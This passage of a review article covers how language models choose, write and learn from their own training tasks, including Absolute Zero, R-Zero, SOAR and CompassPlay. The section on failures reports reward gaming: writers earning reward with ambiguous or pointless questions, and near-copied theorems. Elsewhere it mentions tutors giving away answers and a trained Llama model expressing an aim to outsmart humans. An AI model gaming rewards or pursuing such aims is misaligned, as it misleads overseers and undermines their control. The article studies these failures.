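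A better explanation is that Pikus and colleagues measured difficulty only before training. As a model improves, problems it used to solve half the time become easy and stop producing mixed groups, while some of the hard ones become intermediate in difficulty. When Qwen3-4B trained on the hardest problems, 34 per cent of its groups over the whole of training were mixed, compared with 25 per cent for problems near the median and 4 per cent for the easiest. Across models and tasks, the share of mixed groups accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in improvement. When Bae and colleagues measured pass rates throughout training and removed only the easier problems, their model did worse than with no filter.

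So the two results are compatible. A developer who must choose a small set once at the start should prefer problems that are hard for the model but not hopeless, because they will stay useful for longer. A developer who can keep measuring the model's success rate should choose problems it solves closer to half the time, and update the selection as that rate changes. Some developers favour hard problems even then. Foster and colleagues mention that the developers of Kimi k1.5 chose problems in proportion to the model's failure rate on them.

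### Making hard problems easier to learn from

Whether a problem is too hard also depends on how the model learns from its failures. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, eight attempts include at least one success about 8 per cent of the time, and sixteen about 15 per cent. For problems that the model fails more than 80 per cent of the time, DARE doubles the attempts from eight to sixteen and adds a hint to the extra eight, which is a successful solution the model wrote earlier. Even one right answer from the hinted attempts gives the group a training signal. DARE also gives wrong answers to these problems a small bonus for length, to encourage longer reasoning, so the model can change even when every attempt fails. But the bonus favours long attempts whether or not they are closer to the answer.

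The full DARE method raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hardest level of MATH-500 from 45.5 to 53.6 per cent. Using the same predictor only to select problems had lowered it. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the hints. Zhou and colleagues intended their sampling rule to keep some easy and hard problems in training, but with the settings they report, a problem with an estimated pass rate of 0.5 is billions of times more likely to be drawn than one with a rate of 0.2. The special treatment of easy and hard problems would then have applied very rarely, unless problems with pass rates near 0.5 ran out.

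DARE also cannot give a hint for a problem that the model has never solved. In Rad and colleagues' equations, a pass rate of exactly zero stays at zero however long training lasts. For the rate to rise, someone has to supply a solution, give credit for partial progress or find an easier problem that leads up to the hard one. Some models now write these easier problems for themselves.

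## Agents that choose or write their own tasks

Some agents choose which goals to practise, and some write new problems when the supplied ones are too easy or too hard. They are more like an infant who can look away than a model trained on whatever text its developers supply. Their designers must decide whether to reward the agent for choosing or writing tasks of a certain difficulty or tasks on which it improves.

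### Choosing goals by predicted progress

Oudeyer's robots recorded their errors for each activity. With thousands of goals, an agent may try each one only a few times, too few to measure progress. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) therefore had an agent predict its own progress, even on goals it had never tried.

The agent is a language model with 248 million parameters that plays Little-Zoo, a text game about picking up objects and growing plants and animals. Each goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with the objects available. A growing goal is impossible without water, but the agent has to find that out itself. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, about 20,000 were impossible, 4,000 involved picking something up, 800 involved growing a plant, 175 growing a herbivore and 25 growing a carnivore.

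The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent attempts a goal, and the program records whether it succeeded.
2. A second copy of the language model reads the descriptions of recently attempted goals and learns to predict the agent's chance of success at each.
3. The program also keeps older versions of this predictor. The estimated progress on a goal is the difference, up or down, between the old prediction and the current one.
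4. The agent chooses its next goal with a probability proportional to this estimate. It also makes some random choices, whose share falls from 100 to 20 per cent during training.

The predictor takes a goal's wording as input, so success with one plant also raises its estimates for similar plants. If the predicted chance of growing a certain lion rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the estimated progress is 0.2, even if the agent has never tried to grow it.

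Gaven and colleagues compared the predictor with choosing goals at random, with keeping a separate record for each goal, and with keeping one record for each of five groups that the researchers had defined. Four groups held the different kinds of possible goal, and the fifth held all the impossible ones. Each agent made 500,000 attempts, and the researchers repeated the training eight times. Among the methods that didn't use these groups, only the predictor led to at least 90 per cent success in every category. Agents that kept a separate record for each goal never mastered the carnivore goals.

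The agents that used the researchers' groups learned fastest. They picked a group first when exploring at random, so only a fifth of their random choices were impossible goals, compared with four fifths for agents using the predictor. On new goals, the predictor's success-rate estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the researchers' groups and 0.53 for separate records.

The comparison did not include an agent that chose goals with an intermediate success rate. Such an agent might also have done well, because impossible goals in Little-Zoo always fail and so would never be mistaken for moderately hard ones. The experiment shows that a language model can estimate its progress across thousands of goals, but not that progress is a better target than intermediate difficulty.

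### Models that write their own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model both to write problems about Python programs and to solve them. Some problems ask for a program's output, others for an input that would produce a given output, and others for a program that fits a set of examples. In outline, the training repeats four steps:

1. The model looks at some of its earlier problems and writes a different one.
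2. A computer runs the program to find the right answer. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs.
3. The model attempts the problem several times, and the computer checks its answers.
4. Training rewards the model for correct answers and, separately, for writing a suitable problem.

If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for writing the problem is

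reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used mathematics problems and had no program to check the answers. They trained two copies of a model, one to write questions and the other to solve them. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If a is the share of answers that agree with it, the writer's reward is

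reward = 1 − 2 × |a − 1/2|

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. The solver then trains on questions for which between three and seven of the ten answers agreed.

| Answers counted as correct, out of ten | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
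| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe their rule as favouring moderate difficulty, but the highest reward goes to a problem that the model solves only once. However, a very hard problem usually produces no success at all and earns nothing. For a true pass rate of p and n attempts, the average reward is

average reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten attempts, the average reward follows an inverted U that peaks at a pass rate of about 0.23, so the most rewarded tasks are much harder than those passed half the time. More attempts would move the peak toward even harder tasks.

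Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6. But the reward for writing problems contributed little. The full method raised a general model of the same size from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues had that model write problems but trained it only to solve them, it still reached 45.4.

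In R-Zero, training the question writer helped a smaller model more than a larger one. In Huang and colleagues' main results table, the full method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9 per cent, though their abstract gives a slightly smaller gain. With questions from an untrained writer, the model reached only 45.0. The full method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average from 48.6 to 53.7, and the model reached 52.1 with an untrained writer. Training the smaller model on human-written problems with known answers gave an average of 50.6, so the model's own questions were nearly as useful.

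*Dr. Zero* (2026) extends this approach to agents that answer questions with a search engine. As the solver improves, the question writer gets less reward for simple questions, which encourages it to write questions that take more steps to answer.

### Rewarding difficulty or rewarding improvement

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, compared a reward for difficulty with a reward for measured improvement. They started with competition problems that a 3-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times out of 128. One copy of the model, the teacher, wrote easier problems for another copy, the student. The teacher never saw the hard problems. Its training, which they call SOAR, works as follows:

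1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 problems, with answers.
2. For each set, a copy of the student trains on the problems for ten steps.
3. The copy then attempts a sample of the hard problems.
4. The teacher's reward for the set is the copy's accuracy on these problems minus the original student's accuracy.

The student normally returns to its starting point after each test. But if the teacher's average reward over recent steps exceeds one percentage point, the best-trained copy becomes the new student, and the researchers keep the problems that helped it.

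They then trained new students on these problems together with the hard ones. Students trained on the hard problems alone solved 9.6 per cent of new hard problems from the MATH collection at least once in 32 attempts. Adding the teacher's problems raised this by 9.3 percentage points, and raised the result on another collection, HARP, by 4.2 points. Giving the student four times as many attempts at the hard MATH problems, with no easier ones, added only 2.8 points.

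For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained three teachers with a reward that favoured a pass rate of about 50 per cent. These teachers' problems helped students less on both collections. Some of the teachers wrote very useful problems, but students who trained on one teacher's problems made little or no progress. On a third collection, which neither kind of teacher had trained for, the difficulty-rewarded teachers' problems helped as much as those developed for MATH but less than those developed for HARP.

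The difficulty reward also reduced variety. By one estimate, a set of 128 problems from the untrained model contained about 35 distinct ideas. Sets from teachers rewarded for improvement contained 32 or 35, depending on the collection, and sets from teachers rewarded for difficulty contained 11. Yet the teachers rewarded for difficulty gave correct answers to 55 per cent of their problems, while only 33 per cent of the problems that had helped SOAR's students came with correct answers. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that varied and coherent questions matter more than correct answers for a model stuck on hard problems.

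SOAR takes a lot of computation, because the teacher is rewarded only after students have trained on its problems. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the improvement without that training. For each problem, it calculates the direction in which learning the solution would move the model's parameters. It does the same for a set of reference problems with known solutions. The writer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

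The experimenters compared this reward with Absolute Zero's, keeping the rest of the training the same. The model wrote programming problems, while the reference set was 32 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Reward for writing problems | Programming tests | Mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| None; the model trains only on solving | 55.0 | 48.0 |
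| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Estimated improvement | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The scores for the two rewards are averages of three runs. The 1.5-point advantage in programming is large compared with the variation between runs. The 2.7-point advantage in mathematics is less certain because those scores varied more. It may also come partly from the reference set, which showed the writer that mathematics mattered. The experimenters also built their own version of SOAR. It used 109 hours of processor time for 20 steps, while CompassPlay used 95 hours for 200 steps and reached higher accuracy.

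The results of both experiments favour rewarding improvement over rewarding difficulty, but neither experiment separates progress from usefulness. The improvement rewards depended on problems the researchers had chosen, while the difficulty rewards gave no information about those problems. A writer rewarded for improvement could therefore do better just by learning which subjects would be useful. In this respect, SOAR and CompassPlay resemble Dubey and Griffiths's account, in which knowledge is worth more if the learner will need it. Oudeyer's robots instead pursued progress whether or not it was useful. A test that rewarded the writer for improvement on a broad sample of its own earlier problems would separate the two better.

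CompassPlay also keeps a difficulty requirement. A problem can receive the improvement reward only if the model solves it in some attempts and fails it in others. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) likewise requires a written problem to be both suitably hard and relevant to the target problem.

### How self-written tasks go wrong

A bad question can look moderately hard because it is ambiguous. Suppose a question has two possible readings, and the solver gives the answer to each reading half the time. In R-Zero, the model that writes the questions earns the maximum reward when half the solver's answers agree, so it is fully rewarded for this one. The solver then trains on the question as if one of the two answers were wrong.

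Absolute Zero runs each program to get the right answer, but the question can still be pointless. A program might scramble a number thoroughly and return whether the result is odd or even. It gives the same output every time for a given input, so it passes the check for randomness. But a model that can't work out the scrambling without running the code will guess right half the time and learn nothing, so for that model the problem is a noisy television. With ten attempts, the problem would still earn an average reward of about 0.5.

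In R-Zero, the answers became less reliable as the questions became harder. With GPT-4o as the marker, 79 per cent of the majority answers were correct in the first round, 69 per cent in the second and 63 per cent in the third. A separate check with Gemini as the marker gave 71 per cent in the first round and 49 per cent in the third.

The gains did not last either. A 0.6-billion-parameter model did best after the first round and then got worse, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds before its score dropped sharply in the fourth. Wrong answers can't fully explain this, because the smaller model began to decline when 71 per cent of its answers were still correct, while the larger one was still improving at 49 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that models training only on their own material lose variety or amplify their own biases. Removing the penalty for similar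 questions lowered the average mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8 per cent.

Results were worse when one model filled both roles. Its score peaked after the first round, and its majority answers were less accurate from the start. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but a computer supplies the answers, so the model cannot confirm its own mistakes.

A reward for improvement can also fail by encouraging copying. In CompassPlay's experiments on proving theorems, the writer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reward depended on how well its new theorem matched that proof. The easiest way to get a high reward was to copy the original. After 75 rounds, 96 per cent of the theorems eligible for a reward were near copies, many with only the names changed. Under the difficulty reward, the share had fallen below 1 per cent by round 40. The experimenters stopped most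 of the copying by reducing the reward for theorems that shared many words with the original.

A related problem is that a model tutoring others can raise a student's score by giving away the answer. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) reports that whether a reward for learning gains favours teaching over giving answers depends on how the designers measure learning. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) deals with bad questions more directly, by giving no reward for an invalid problem, however hard it looks.

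Zhao and colleagues also found some worrying text in the reasoning of a Llama model they had trained with Absolute Zero. One passage included the aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few such outputs are not enough to establish that having the model write its own problems caused them, but Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

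### Tasks with no checkable answer

No program can decide whether a letter of complaint is well written, so developers often use another language model as the judge, with a list of criteria for each task. As with checkable problems, the model being trained learns nothing from a task if all its attempts are equally good.

*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) makes tasks harder when this happens. At the start of each pass through the training tasks, a larger model, the tutor, compares two of the smaller model's responses to each task. If it finds no difference in quality and no real weakness in either, it adds one requirement to the task and matching criteria to the judge's list. For example, it might require the letter to mention the date on which the company promised a repair. On the next pass, it checks the harder version in the same way.

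They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 4,000 requests that people had made to a chatbot. Its average score on three tests of following complex instructions was 49.1 out of 100 before training, 50.5 after training on the unchanged requests and 52.0 after training with the tutor. Making the requests harder without looking at the model's responses gave 50.2. Adding requirements to every task, to random tasks or in response to a different model's answers worked less well than the tutor's choices. These comparisons suggest the benefit came from matching the tasks to the learner and not just from making them harder.

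The tutor adds requirements to tasks that are too easy but doesn't simplify those that are too hard. The gain of 1.5 points over unchanged requests is small, and Kim and colleagues measured its uncertainty by repeating the tests, not the training.

### Is such an agent curious?

If curiosity is whatever directs a learner to useful new knowledge, MAGELLAN's agent can reasonably be called curious. Ten and colleagues, who treat human curiosity as a way of gaining knowledge efficiently, separate what a system does and why from how it does it. Their example is a car's thermostat. We can explain that it is there to stop the engine overheating without mentioning wax or valves. Similarly, an agent that practises whatever it is getting better at could be curious even though it has no brain.

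The fact that designers wrote the agent's rule isn't a strong objection, since people didn't choose the mechanisms behind their curiosity either. Supporters of the learning progress theory argue that evolution favoured a large and varied set of skills. Gaven and colleagues call learners "autotelic" if they invent, select and pursue their own goals. Their own agent fits only part of that description, because it selects goals from a list the researchers supplied.

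One reason to doubt that these agents are curious is that curiosity may be a feeling. Meng and Cui (2026), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information*, point out that people experience curiosity as rewarding, while a program imitates this by adding a number to its reward. If curiosity is a feeling of deprivation, as Loewenstein thought, then better test scores can't show that an agent has it. Liquin's experiments also showed that what people feel curious about and what they choose to pursue can differ, and we can observe only what these agents choose.

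Meng and Cui also contrast the inverted U of human curiosity with artificial rewards that keep growing with novelty, so that designers have to add safeguards against randomness. That contrast doesn't fit R-Zero, whose reward falls when questions are too easy or too hard, or MAGELLAN, whose agent has no progress to follow on goals it has mastered or can't learn. But both systems support Meng and Cui's broader point, because the designers built the safeguard in. Meng and Cui add that people often pursue a particular question, while most artificial curiosity is broad exploration.

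Sundaram and colleagues place SOAR outside curiosity in the strict sense, arguing that self-play has to go "beyond pure curiosity by grounding the process in actual performance". SOAR's teacher gets no reward for a problem that teaches the student something the outside test doesn't cover. If curiosity is a drive for information that brings no other reward, Absolute Zero and R-Zero come closer to it, because their rewards for writing problems don't depend on an outside test. Even so, the models write problems only when the training program prompts them to, and the reported tests measure how well they solve problems, not whether they would look for new ones on their own.
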